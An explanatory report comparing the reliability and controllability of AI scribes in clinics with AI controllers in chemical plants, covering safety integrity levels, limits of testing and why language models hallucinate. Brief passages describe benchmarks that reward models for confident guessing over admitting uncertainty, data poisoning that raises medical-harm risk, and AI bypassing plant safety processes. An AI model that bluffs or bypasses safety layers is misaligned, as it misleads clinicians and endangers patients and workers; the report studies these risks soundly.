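# Reliability and Controllability of AI in Healthcare and Industrial Process Control

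## What reliability and controllability mean in a clinic and in a plant

Engineers look for reliability and controllability before they let people depend on a machine. Roughly, a reliable system does what its users need often enough for the purpose, and a controllable one lets people correct or stop it when it does not. Both are now open questions for artificial intelligence (AI) in clinics and process plants, where mistakes can injure people. Hospitals and general practices already use software that drafts medical notes and suggests treatments. Process plants, such as refineries and chemical works, use automatic controllers to move valves and pumps, and some developers want AI to do part of that work. The two settings use the same terms but have little else in common, so a result from one needs to be checked before it is applied to the other.

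In England, an AI scribe (software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note) replaced a prescribed drug with another with a similar name. The country's statutory patient watchdog collected the case, and The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026) reports it along with several others. If the doctor signs such a note and a letter repeating the error goes to the patient's own practice, a second doctor may renew the prescription for the wrong drug.

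The plant error is hypothetical. A chemical reactor gives off heat as it runs, and water in a jacket around it carries the heat away. An AI controller wrongly estimates the state of the process and raises the setpoint (the temperature that the cooling system should hold) by thirty degrees. The water valve closes a little, so the contents warm up, react faster and give off more heat.

Past accidents that did not involve AI show how dangerous a loss of cooling can be. In December 2007, a reactor at T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, exploded and killed four people. The US Chemical Safety Board, or CSB (2009), traced the explosion to a runaway reaction that probably resulted from inadequate cooling. A blocked water pipe or a failed valve may have been enough to start it, according to ISHN's *Runaway Explosion at T2 Laboratories video released by CSB*.

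### The vocabulary

A hallucination is a model-generated statement that neither the model's input nor the facts support. The wrong drug counts as one if "input" means what people said in the room. If the scribe's speech recognition misheard the name and its text generator copied the mistake, the generator's output matched its own input, but the scribe as a whole still put a false statement in the record.

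Not everyone uses "hallucination" this way. The Next Web says that real sentences rendered slightly wrong, not hallucinated facts, misled people in the English cases, although one of its examples is an instruction to continue Prozac that the doctor had neither given nor discussed. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) classifies wrong drugs as "incorrect information" and reserves "hallucinations" for fabricated content. A Stanford pilot described in TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* also counted inaccuracies and hallucinations separately. A low published hallucination rate may therefore leave out errors that worry pharmacists, such as wrong drugs.

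An omission is relevant information, or a needed action, that the model leaves out. One English AI scribe dropped a consultant's instruction that the patient should seek a repeat prescription for migraine medication. Another dropped "null" from the test result "null demyelination", so the patient appeared to have the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. This error is both an omission and a hallucination. In a plant, the typical omission is a needed action, such as opening a valve. The term "hallucination" fits the plant less well because a setpoint is a command, not a statement, though a wrong setpoint may result from a false estimate of the reactor's state.

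Safety engineers also distinguish between hazard, harm and risk. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Harm is injury to people, or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A wrong drug name in a signed note is a hazard, and harm occurs if the patient takes the drug and it injures them. At the reactor, the main hazard is the heat-releasing reaction, which is present even during normal operation. The wrong setpoint raises the risk from that hazard.

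Ontario shows why the distinction matters. The Auditor General of Ontario found that, in tests on simulated consultations, 12 of the 20 scribes the province had approved recorded a different drug from the one prescribed. Yet officials have received no reports of patient harm linked to the roughly 5,000 physicians who use scribes there, according to Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*, a law firm's post. Both can be true because the tests established a hazard but used only two recordings per system, too few to show how often wrong drugs enter real notes. And when few patients would think to blame a note, the absence of reports is weak evidence that no harm occurred.

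Reliability is the probability that a system does what its users require, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses. The time or number of uses matters because the chance of at least one failure grows with use. Suppose that one note in a hundred contains a wrong drug and that the errors are independent. A doctor who writes 20 notes a day has a 0.99^20, or about 82%, chance of getting through the day without a wrong drug, and so would put at least one into the record on nearly one working day in five. A controller runs continuously, so engineers count its failures per hour or per year instead. A long run without failure is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, since T2 was making its 175th batch when the reactor burst.

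It is unsettled what users should require of an AI scribe. In *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), an account of its own research, the watchdog Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes lead to more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians' written notes.

### Two meanings of controllability

Control theorists and safety engineers use "controllability" for different things, and the difference causes real confusion when they meet over an AI controller.

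In control theory, a system is controllable if some choice of inputs can bring it from any state to any other in finite time. The reactor makes a good example. Let T be the temperature of the contents and J the temperature of the jacket, both measured as deviations from normal, and let u be the adjustment to the cooling. Near normal conditions a simple model is:

dT/dt = hT + a(J − T)
dJ/dt = b(T − J) + cu

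Here h stands for the extra heat that the reaction gives off as it warms, a and b for the heat that passes between contents and jacket, and c for the effect of the cooling water on the jacket. Rudolf Kalman's standard test checks whether the input reaches every state variable, directly or through the others. For this model, the test requires a determinant equal to −ac² to be nonzero, so the reactor is controllable whenever a and c are both nonzero, meaning that the water affects the jacket and the jacket affects the contents.

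The variable h does not appear in the test. A reactor close to a runaway passes as easily as one far from it, because the theory lets u be as large as necessary, while a real valve can open only so far. The test also does not specify who or what chooses u.

In the safety sense, controllability is the degree to which people or protective systems can direct, limit, correct and stop the AI, not the reactor. A reactor that is controllable in Kalman's sense can have an AI controller that nobody is able to override in time. The safety sense determines whether people may depend on the AI, so "controllability" without qualification has this meaning from here on.

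A system can be reliable without being easy to control, and vice versa. An AI scribe that makes frequent mistakes is unreliable, but it is easy to control if the doctor reads each draft line by line. A plant controller that errs once in ten years is reliable but hard to control if no operator or device can block its commands.

### How the systems work

Developers train a large language model (LLM) to predict the next fragment of a text, which is a word or part of one. The model computes a probability for every possible next fragment, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Further training on examples and people's ratings enables the model to write, summarise and answer questions. A drug name in an LLM's summary is therefore one or more fragments that had a high probability at that point in the text. Looking the drug up in the patient's chart is a separate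 step that a developer has to build.

AI scribes combine such a model with a microphone. They record and transcribe the conversation, then produce a summary for the record and often a letter. Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations, such as a warning that an inpatient may be developing sepsis, or a suggested treatment. Some of this software uses LLMs, and much of it uses older predictive models. The distinction between scribes and decision support matters legally. The Next Web reported that in August 2026 the British medicines regulator explained that a system that only transcribes is not a medical device, while one that suggests a diagnosis or a treatment may well be.

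In a plant, the basic arrangement is the closed loop, in which a controller reads sensors and acts on equipment without a person approving each action. For example, a sensor measures the temperature, and the controller compares the measurement with the setpoint and computes from the difference how far to open the cooling valve. The valve changes the flow of water, the temperature responds, and the sensor measures again. AI can replace the controller's calculation, or it can choose the setpoint for an ordinary controller, as in the reactor example. If the AI chooses the wrong setpoint, the ordinary controller can work correctly and still bring the reactor to the wrong temperature. An alarm that monitors the gap between measurement and setpoint will not sound, because the two agree.

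For this reason, plants with dangerous processes add a safety instrumented system alongside the control loop, with its own sensors, logic and valves, to bring the plant to a safe state when the process crosses a limit. It compares the temperature with a fixed limit, so a bad setpoint doesn't affect when it acts. Engineers grade such safety functions by permitted failure probability, in four bands called safety integrity levels. The protection lasts only while the safety system stays separate from the control loop. In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It lists the bypassing of safety processes among the risks of adding AI to operational technology, the hardware and software that runs physical plant.

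### The two settings compared

| | Note from an AI scribe | Setpoint from an AI controller |
|---|---|---|
| Time to act | Until someone relies on the note: hours to years | Seconds to minutes, sometimes longer |
| Who sees the error first | The clinician who signs, or else the patient | Often nobody; a sensor reading or an alarm comes first |
| Can anyone undo it? | The text, yes; a dose already taken, no | The command, yes; heat already released, no |
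| Can anyone write down correct behaviour in advance? | In fragments | The limits, if people understand the process |

The emergency at T2 lasted about ten minutes. The process operator had a colleague telephone the owners about a cooling problem at 1:23 pm, and the reactor burst at 1:33 pm, according to *Explosion at T2 Laboratories*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. The owners spent part of that time returning to the site. Ten minutes is not long enough to work out why a model chose a setpoint, and barely long enough to decide to distrust it. But errors in plants can also develop slowly, and CISA also warns of process models that drift over time. In healthcare, a decision-support warning in intensive care leaves far less time to respond than a clinic letter does.

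In the clinic, by contrast, nothing forces the discovery of an error. The clinician who signs the note is supposed to find it. Healthwatch England heard several accounts of patients noticing errors that the professional had missed, but one patient who caught a misdiagnosis in a summary was a healthcare professional, with training most patients lack. Ontario did not require its doctors to attest in the software that they had checked a note. Safety researchers quoted in HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026) worry that a later doctor will rely on a bad note.

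Correcting the text of a record is trivial, but the error may already have caused harm. The patient with the false diagnosis got it corrected "eventually" and described the experience as very traumatising. By then, a letter may have gone out and somebody may have acted on it. Similarly, an operator can reverse a setpoint in a second, but the reactor may have passed the point where that helps. Heat release rises roughly exponentially with temperature, while heat removal through the jacket rises only in proportion to the temperature difference across the wall. Above some temperature, the reaction releases heat faster than the jacket can remove it, even with the valve fully open.

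Plant engineers have a large advantage because they can write "never above this temperature" in a line of logic and test whether a device enforces it. No comparable rule defines a good clinical note. A developer can require that every drug in the note also appear in the transcript, which would catch some errors but not mistakes in the transcript itself. Other failings have no obvious rule to catch them. For example, a psychotherapist in California told HealthDay that how manic patients speak matters more than what they say, and that his AI scribe struggles with this. In Ontario, medical professionals had to read the notes one by one to find the errors.

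Even the plant's advantage depends on people knowing their chemistry, because they won't know to set a limit against a hazard they haven't recognised, whether or not the controller is an AI. CSB's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026), on a 2024 accident in Louisville, Kentucky, lists both the understanding of reaction hazards and "Safe Operating Limits" among its safety issues. CSB also found that the company at T2 had not recognised the hazards of its own process.

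### Why the question is current

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 31.5% of US hospitals used generative AI (AI that produces new text, images or other content) integrated with their electronic health records in 2024, and another 24.7% planned to within a year. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% used generative AI in some form in 2025, but this includes tools that are not connected to the record, which the earlier survey did not ask about. Counting only integrated tools, the 2025 share was 61%, nearly double the 2024 share and more than the hospitals had planned.

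In the 2025 survey, 73% of hospitals reported using AI scribes, 54% clinical decision support of some kind, and 34% AI-generated discharge summaries for patients. One informed person answered for each hospital, and the response rate was 55%. A hospital with a single pilot ward counts the same as one where every doctor uses a scribe. Scribes were much less common in British general practice. *Ambient AI in Primary Care* surveyed 1,003 GPs in August 2025 and found that 14% used a scribe and 39% intended to adopt one soon.

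Developers have begun to use the two sectors as a selling point. AMI Labs, a research company whose team includes the computer scientist Yann LeCun, aims at applications "where reliability, controllability, and safety really matter", including industrial process control and healthcare. Its approach relies on world models, learned models that predict how a situation will change, often given an action. It also calls the systems it is building "controllable and safe", apparently using "controllable" in the safety sense rather than Kalman's. But the company's statement doesn't define any of these terms or give a failure rate, time limit or means of stopping the system that a hospital or plant could hold the company to.

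## How reliable a safety function must be, and how that is shown

Process engineers already have standard bands for the kind of failure rate that AMI Labs left out. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) defines these bands, called safety integrity levels (SILs), in IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in any industry and in IEC 61511 for process plants. A SIL applies to a safety function, one protective action from sensor to valve, such as flooding the reactor's jacket with emergency cooling water when the temperature passes a limit. A safety instrumented system may carry out many such functions, each with its own SIL.

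### The four bands

*Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) lists both failure measures in the table. *SIL Calculations* (The 61508 Association, 2024) gives the risk reduction factor, which is the inverse of the probability of failure on demand.

| SIL | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour |
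|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The probability of failure on demand suits a function that is rarely needed. The emergency cooling may sit idle for years, and a valve that seizes during that time causes no harm until the reactor overheats. Engineers therefore want to know how likely the function is to be in a failed state when a demand arrives. The hourly failure rate suits a function that works continuously to keep the process safe. Lundteigen and Rausand note in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* that a dangerous failure of such a function may cause an accident directly.

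Under IEC 61511, engineers use the probability of failure per demand for a function that faces less than one demand a year. If demands are more frequent but the function still acts only on demand, they may use either that probability or the failure rate per hour. Lundteigen and colleagues complain that IEC gives no guidance on which to choose. The choice makes little difference to the grade of a function that faces about one demand a year, because the limits in the two columns differ by a factor of 10,000, which is close to the 8,760 hours in a year.

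A rate of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour amounts to one in about 11 years. That is the lowest rate that IEC (2003), a since-revised edition of IEC 61511, lets engineers assume for an ordinary control system that doesn't meet the standard. The SIL 4 band runs from one dangerous failure in 11,000 years to one in 114,000. IEC calls single functions at that level rare in the process industry and tells designers to avoid them where they reasonably can, by making the process safer or adding other protection.

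### From a tolerable accident rate to a SIL

To find which band a function needs, engineers work backwards from the accident rate that the company will tolerate. Suppose that the reactor from the previous section has an ordinary controller, which lets it overheat dangerously 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. A relief valve then prevents an explosion in all but one case in 100. The company tolerates 5 explosions in a million years. If F is the emergency cooling's probability of failure on demand, then:

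0.1 × 0.01 × F ≤ 0.000005, so F ≤ 0.005

The emergency cooling may fail at most 5 times in 1,000 demands, which puts it in SIL 2.

Now the company installs an AI controller that handles the normal process well but lets the reactor overheat once a year:

1 × 0.01 × F ≤ 0.000005, so F ≤ 0.0005

The emergency cooling now has to be a SIL 3 function, although neither the reactor nor the company's tolerance for risk has changed. Any savings from the AI controller have to cover the extra cost of meeting SIL 3.

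Stricter reliability targets can require spare hardware and more frequent tests. Lundteigen and colleagues report that IEC 61511 allows a SIL 2 function to have no spare hardware if demands are rare, whereas a SIL 3 function must keep working if any one component fails. Using hypothetical but realistic failure rates, they calculate that a function with one sensor, one logic unit and one valve must be tested about every 100 days to stay within a limit of 5 failures in 1,000 demands. For a limit of 5 in 10,000, it must be tested every 10 days. They warn that very frequent tests wear out the equipment.

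Adding hardware helps less than a simple calculation suggests. The 61508 Association works through a function with three pressure sensors and two shut-off valves, tested yearly, and first gets a risk reduction factor of 777 by assuming that each test reveals every hidden fault. The factor falls to 295 in a more realistic calculation, which allows for tests that miss some faults, including 15% of those in the valves, and for more shared failures among the sensors. That is enough for the reactor with its old controller, which needs 200, but far short of the 2,000 it needs with the AI.

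The multiplication is also valid only if the layers fail independently. IEC asks assessors to look for common causes, such as a deposit that plugs both the relief valve and the safety system's sensors, or a fault in a type of device that the controller and the safety system share. Suppose one demand in 1,000 coincides with a fault that disables both protections. At one demand a year, this alone would cause 1,000 explosions in a million years, 200 times the tolerable number. An AI controller that shares a temperature sensor with the emergency cooling introduces such a common cause.

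### Why medical devices have no such table

Medical device manufacturers follow ISO 14971, a risk management standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). They first write a plan that defines grades of probability and severity and assigns a risk level to each combination, according to MedDeviceGuide's *ISO 14971 Risk Management for Medical Devices*. Under such a plan, frequent minor inconvenience might be acceptable, but anything more than a remote chance of death would not be. Under European rules, manufacturers then reduce each risk as far as possible, check that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and monitor harm after the device goes on sale, according to Casus Consulting.

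The relevant probability is that of harm, which can be far lower than that of an error. Suppose an AI scribe puts a wrong drug in one note in 100, doctors miss one in five of these errors, and one in ten of the missed errors injures a patient. The result is one injury per 5,000 notes. The developer can measure the scribe's error rate by testing, but the other two rates depend on people and clinics it does not control.

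ISO (2020) requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but leaves the levels to the manufacturer. The benefit check suggests that this is because acceptable risk depends on how much the device helps the patient. A one in 1,000 chance of death could be acceptable in an implant that keeps people with failing hearts alive, but not in a thermometer. Some probabilities also cannot be known in advance, and the companion guidance (ISO, 2020) has separate clauses on systematic faults (design errors, including all software bugs) and on risks whose probability cannot be estimated.

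Because of this flexibility, two developers of similar decision-support software could set quite different limits and both follow ISO 14971. A hospital that wants to compare the products therefore has to ask for the developers' criteria as well as their certificates. The British regulator doesn't count a scribe that only transcribes as a medical device, so the developer of such a scribe may not need to write any criteria.

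### How many trials without a failure

Once there is a limit, the supplier has to show that the system meets it. The most direct evidence is a long series of trials without a failure, and a short derivation gives the number of trials needed.

Let p be the probability that the system fails in one trial. The probability that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is at the limit or worse, the test should expose the system at least 95% of the time, so a clean run should have a probability of at most 5%:

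(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05
n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. The answer is therefore close to 3/p.

To show at 95% confidence that a function fails less than once in 1,000 demands, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. For a system that runs continuously, the tester counts hours instead of trials. Showing a rate below one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3, takes about 30 million failure-free hours, or 3,400 years. Testing a hundred identical copies at once would still take 34 years. If one failure occurs during the test, the required total rises by more than half, from 3,000 trials to about 4,700 in the first example, assuming that nobody changes the system in response.

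The emergency cooling needs 600 trials without a failure to show that it meets its old limit, and 6,000 for the new one. Waiting for that many real demands would take about 6,000 years in both cases, because the AI controller raises the required number of trials and the frequency of demands by the same factor. So engineers have to create the demands themselves, for example by feeding a false high temperature to the sensor input.

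The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate an upper limit on the error rate from a small test. Ontario's auditors tested each AI scribe on two recordings. If a scribe got the drug right both times, we could say with 95% confidence only that it gets the drug wrong less than 78% of the time.

All these numbers depend on three assumptions. The trials must be independent, because testing 3,000 near-copies of one consultation reveals little more than testing one. The test conditions must match the conditions of use, including how often difficult cases come up. The system must also stay the same during the test and afterwards. In practice, someone must also recognise each failure. This is easy for an emergency valve, but for a scribe, a clinician has to compare each note with its recording. At five minutes a note, checking 3,000 notes takes 250 hours.

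### Why testing runs out

Two papers from 1993 applied this arithmetic to software that must be extremely reliable. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a requirement typical of aircraft: at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Observing one failure of a system that just meets this requirement would take 1.14 million years on average, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once. Butler and Finelli saw little prospect of testing more than about ten copies of such expensive systems.

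They then looked at two ways around the problem. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program went from failing on 98% of inputs after its first fix to failing on 0.08% after its sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target. The last bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

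The other approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, coincident failures were far more common than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli add that people could test a system for 100 years, see no coincident failures and wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. The same warning applies when several AI models check one another, and more strongly if the models were trained on much the same data.

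The other paper, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), uses Bayesian statistics, which start from an observer's prior belief and update it with evidence. It shows that an observer with no prior belief who has seen a system run for t hours without a failure should give even odds that it will survive another t hours. By the same formula, after 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 95% chance of surviving just the next 53. To give even odds of a billion hours without failure, an observer must first see a billion such hours or start with strong reasons to believe the system is reliable.

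Both papers claim that nobody could know beforehand, from testing alone, that a particular software system would be very reliable. They don't show that such reliability is impossible. Some telephone switches, for example, reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4 while recognising that very high reliability is very hard to demonstrate this way.

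Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs and that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million-year test shrinks to 16 days. They consider this estimate optimistic, partly because someone still has to decide whether each answer is right. Even so, the exception suits the emergency cooling better than the AI controller. Engineers can put a function that acts once a year through thousands of artificial demands, but a controller that acts every second makes over 30 million decisions a year, each depending on the ones before.

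Computers have become much faster since 1993, so simulation now allows far more trials. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept this but point out that the doubt is now about the simulator and whatever judges the outputs. At T2, a simulator built on the company's incomplete understanding of its process would probably have left out the runaway that destroyed the plant, even if it had run millions of batches.

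### What updates and new inputs do to the count

A change to the system breaks the third assumption. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this can make the software. To trust the fixed version as much as the old one, users need either another long run without failure or a good reason to believe the fix did no damage.

Their paper is about conventional software, but the same logic applies to AI, where a good reason is probably harder to find. A programmer who changes ten lines of code can often show which functions they affect. Retraining a model may change all its parameters, and therefore its behaviour on cases unrelated to the reason for the update, so the cautious course is to restart the count from zero.

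A doctor who writes 20 notes a day would take 150 working days to produce 3,000 notes. If the developer updates the scribe every month, no version lasts long enough for that doctor to test it. A group of 150 doctors could produce the notes in a day, but someone would still have to check them all, and the result would apply only to clinics like theirs. A hospital also needs to know when the model changes, or it may keep relying on results for a version it no longer has.

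New inputs can reduce reliability just as much, even if the model doesn't change. For example, an AI scribe might make a serious error in one in 1,000 ordinary consultations but in one in 20 that go through an interpreter. In a clinic where 1% of consultations need an interpreter, its overall error rate is about 0.15%. If the hospital moves it to a clinic where 30% do, the rate rises to about 1.6%, roughly ten times as high. An accurate test result from the first clinic therefore doesn't predict the error rate at the second. Littlewood and Strigini argue more generally that reliability belongs to a product in a particular environment, and they knew of no way to convert a figure from one environment to another.

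In a plant, a new supplier of raw material could have the same effect. The AI can also change the conditions by running the reactor closer to its limits than the old controller did. The emergency cooling may then have to stop faster temperature rises than those it was tested on.

### Evidence besides testing

Suppliers usually want to add other evidence, such as a good record with earlier products. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it will succeed again is 11/12, according to a formula that Littlewood and Strigini give. This is encouraging, but it leaves a 1 in 12 chance of failure, far higher than one in 10,000. The estimate also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones. Nobody has a good measure of similarity for software, so a developer would struggle to argue that ten successful AI scribes are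 good evidence about its first reactor controller.

Much of IEC 61508 relies on following good practice, and the methods it recommends become stricter as the SIL rises. Littlewood and Strigini think this approach is reasonable but call it "astonishing" that, in 2011, the standard's users still had no agreement on what reliability they could claim from following the methods for a given level. IEC partly concedes this in a note to the SIL tables, where it recognises that people can assess many systematic causes of failure only qualitatively. The risk reduction factor of 295 in the earlier example accounts for random hardware faults but not for design mistakes, which would add to the risk.

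A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, which no test can. But a proof is about a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. A proof also needs a precise rule for correct behaviour, and there is none for clinical notes. Mechanical engineers can allow for what their models miss by building a beam stronger than they think necessary. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this rarely works for software, because software fails on particular combinations of events rather than when a load becomes too great.

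Combining this evidence with testing gives more confidence than any of it alone, but they judged that this was still not enough to reach the levels that aircraft need. In 2011 they added that they had never meant to set a single numerical limit, because a shutdown program of a few lines and a national air traffic system allow very different amounts of evidence.

The most practical advice in this literature is to design the system so that its safety doesn't depend on a level of reliability that can't be demonstrated. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, recommend keeping the number of interacting parts small enough to analyse, and Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting safety-critical functions in separate, simple subsystems. A similar guideline in the British nuclear industry barred safety analysts from assuming that critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000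 demands, however good it seemed. If a plant needed greater reliability, other protection had to provide it.

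## Why language models state false things about patients

A large language model can produce a false statement even when its code runs as intended, because the first stage of its training rewards likely text, whether or not it is true. A conventional shutdown program, by contrast, fails when somebody specified or wrote it incorrectly.

In this stage, called pretraining, the training software adjusts the model to reduce a penalty, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next in a document. The penalty is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The average penalty falls as the model's probabilities approach the frequencies in the documents, and it does not depend on whether the documents are true.

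Suppose 80% of the clinical notes in a model's training data say "no known drug allergies", and the model has to fill in the allergies heading for a typical patient without any other information. It gets the lowest average training penalty by giving that phrase a probability of 80%. If the software then always picks the most likely text, it will write the phrase for every such patient and be wrong about one in five. The false notes will read just as well as the true ones because the wording is identical.

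A transcript of the consultation makes the model more likely to write what people said in the room, which is why AI scribes get most things right. But the transcript only changes the probability of each possible next word. Unless a developer adds a separate step, the system doesn't check whether the finished sentence is true.

### Errors that follow from the statistics

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025; three of the four authors work at OpenAI) derives a minimum error rate for pretrained models. It relates writing statements to the apparently easier task of sorting them into valid and invalid. Any language model can do this sorting if we count a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above some threshold. A model that makes many sorting errors must also make many errors in the statements it writes.

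Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| members. Half of the sorting test consists of valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training data, and half consists of errors picked at random from E. With the threshold at 1/|E|:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the gap between how often the model generates statements above the threshold and how often they occur in the training data.

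In the proof, twice the misclassification rate equals the share of errors above the threshold plus the share of valid text below it. Each error above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/|E|, so the model generates these errors at least as often as their share of E. The model also generates statements below the threshold as often as they appear in the training data, to within δ. Each valid statement below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output. The rest of the output below the threshold must be errors.

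For example, a person's birthday may never appear in the training data. The model then gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it classifies every date as invalid. This is wrong only for the true date, but that date makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is 50%. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 99.7%, which matches how often a model that names a date at random is wrong. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

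*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) links hallucination to facts that appear only once in the training data, using an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of the first 100 birds in a survey are the only ones of their species so far, the next bird has about a 20% chance of being a new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem in the 2025 paper subtracts a correction of 12 percentage points for a million training examples and 1.5 for 100 million, so the simple version holds only for very large datasets.

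A patient's allergies, doses and surgery dates are almost as hard to predict from other facts as a birthday, and for most patients they appear in no training document. The model can get them only from its input. The same reasoning suggests that models make more errors about a drug interaction known from one case report than about aspirin, because fewer training documents mention the interaction.

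This argument doesn't depend on models writing one fragment at a time, unlike Yann LeCun's claim that errors multiply with the length of the output. It also doesn't cover every cause of error. Some models are too weak for a task. For example, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the related model R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and found one. Training data also contain falsehoods. NYU Langone describes an experiment in which corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data with misinformation significantly raised the risk of medical harm.

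### Why models keep guessing

Training after pretraining can teach a model to write "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the industry's tests discourage this answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

On a test of 100 questions, a model might answer 60 correctly, while its best guess on each of the other 40 has a 30% chance of being right.

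| | Guesses on all 40 | Says "I don't know" to all 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 72 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 28 | 0 |
| Score with no penalty for wrong answers | 72 | 60 |
| Score with 3 points off per wrong answer | −12 | 60 |

A developer who wants to top the usual leaderboards should therefore prefer the model that guesses. Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence threshold, t, and that graders deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p exceeds t. A threshold of 75% gives a penalty of 3 points (the paper prints 2, apparently a slip). A doctor might want a threshold of 99% for a drug dose, which makes the penalty 99 points.

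Ideally, the penalty for a wrong answer would reflect the harm it does, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical for general benchmarks because the harm varies with the use. It seems more practical for a hospital testing one product for one job. Kalai and colleagues don't compare models trained under the two scoring rules, so it is unclear how much of the problem the usual scoring explains.

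### What sets off errors in clinical text

Missing information is the most obvious trigger. A note template has a heading for allergies even when nobody mentioned them, and the most likely text under that heading is an ordinary-looking entry rather than a blank. Models also add small details. In one published example, a patient with chest pain denied "edema", swelling that can occur anywhere in the body, but the summary said she denied leg swelling.

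Negation is risky because one short word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. When the English scribe dropped "null" from "null demyelination", the result was still plausible, so someone reading only the note could not tell that a word was missing.

Long records give a model more to leave out and more dates to confuse. Researchers gave GPT-4o the published case of a man with leg weakness, bruises and loose teeth, and asked it for a timeline. It omitted his gastric bypass from six years earlier, which one reviewer considered crucial to the diagnosis. Another reviewer noted that it put findings from the clinic and the emergency department at the wrong times.

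The same researchers tested 11 models on seven sets of medical tasks. Physicians who audited the remaining hallucinations traced 64 to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or timing rather than to gaps in knowledge. Consistent with this, asking models to reason step by step reduced hallucinations in 86% of the comparisons, and general-purpose models gave more responses free of hallucinations than medical models did (a median of 77% versus 51%). More medical training data may therefore do little to reduce hallucinations in a model that confuses the order of events.

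The audit percentages are probably less precise than they look. When seven medically trained annotators labelled models' errors on 20 case reports, their agreement about the type of error averaged only 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the errors they marked, like the missing gastric bypass, were also omissions rather than hallucinations.

The researchers' survey of 70 "clinicians" is weaker evidence. They report that 91.8% had encountered medical hallucinations and that 84.7% thought these could harm patients. But only 23 of the 75 people who took part were physicians, while 29 were medical researchers and 15 were data scientists or analysts. In a more detailed breakdown, only 37 people had encountered hallucinations, which doesn't fit the 91.8%. The respondents answered from memory in late 2024, and they reported hallucinations most often for literature reviews. Of the 59 who rated the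 impact, seven called it high or very high. The survey doesn't show how often models hallucinate or whether any of the errors reached a patient.

Language models may also repeat outdated guidance. If doctors recommended a treatment for 20 years and abandoned it last spring, it appears in far more training text than its replacement. A model trained before the change had no training text about the replacement, and even one trained later may give the old advice a higher probability unless its input includes the new guideline.

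### False details already in the input

A model can also repeat a mistake that was already in the patient's record. This isn't strictly a hallucination, because the input supports the statement, but it can still harm the patient.

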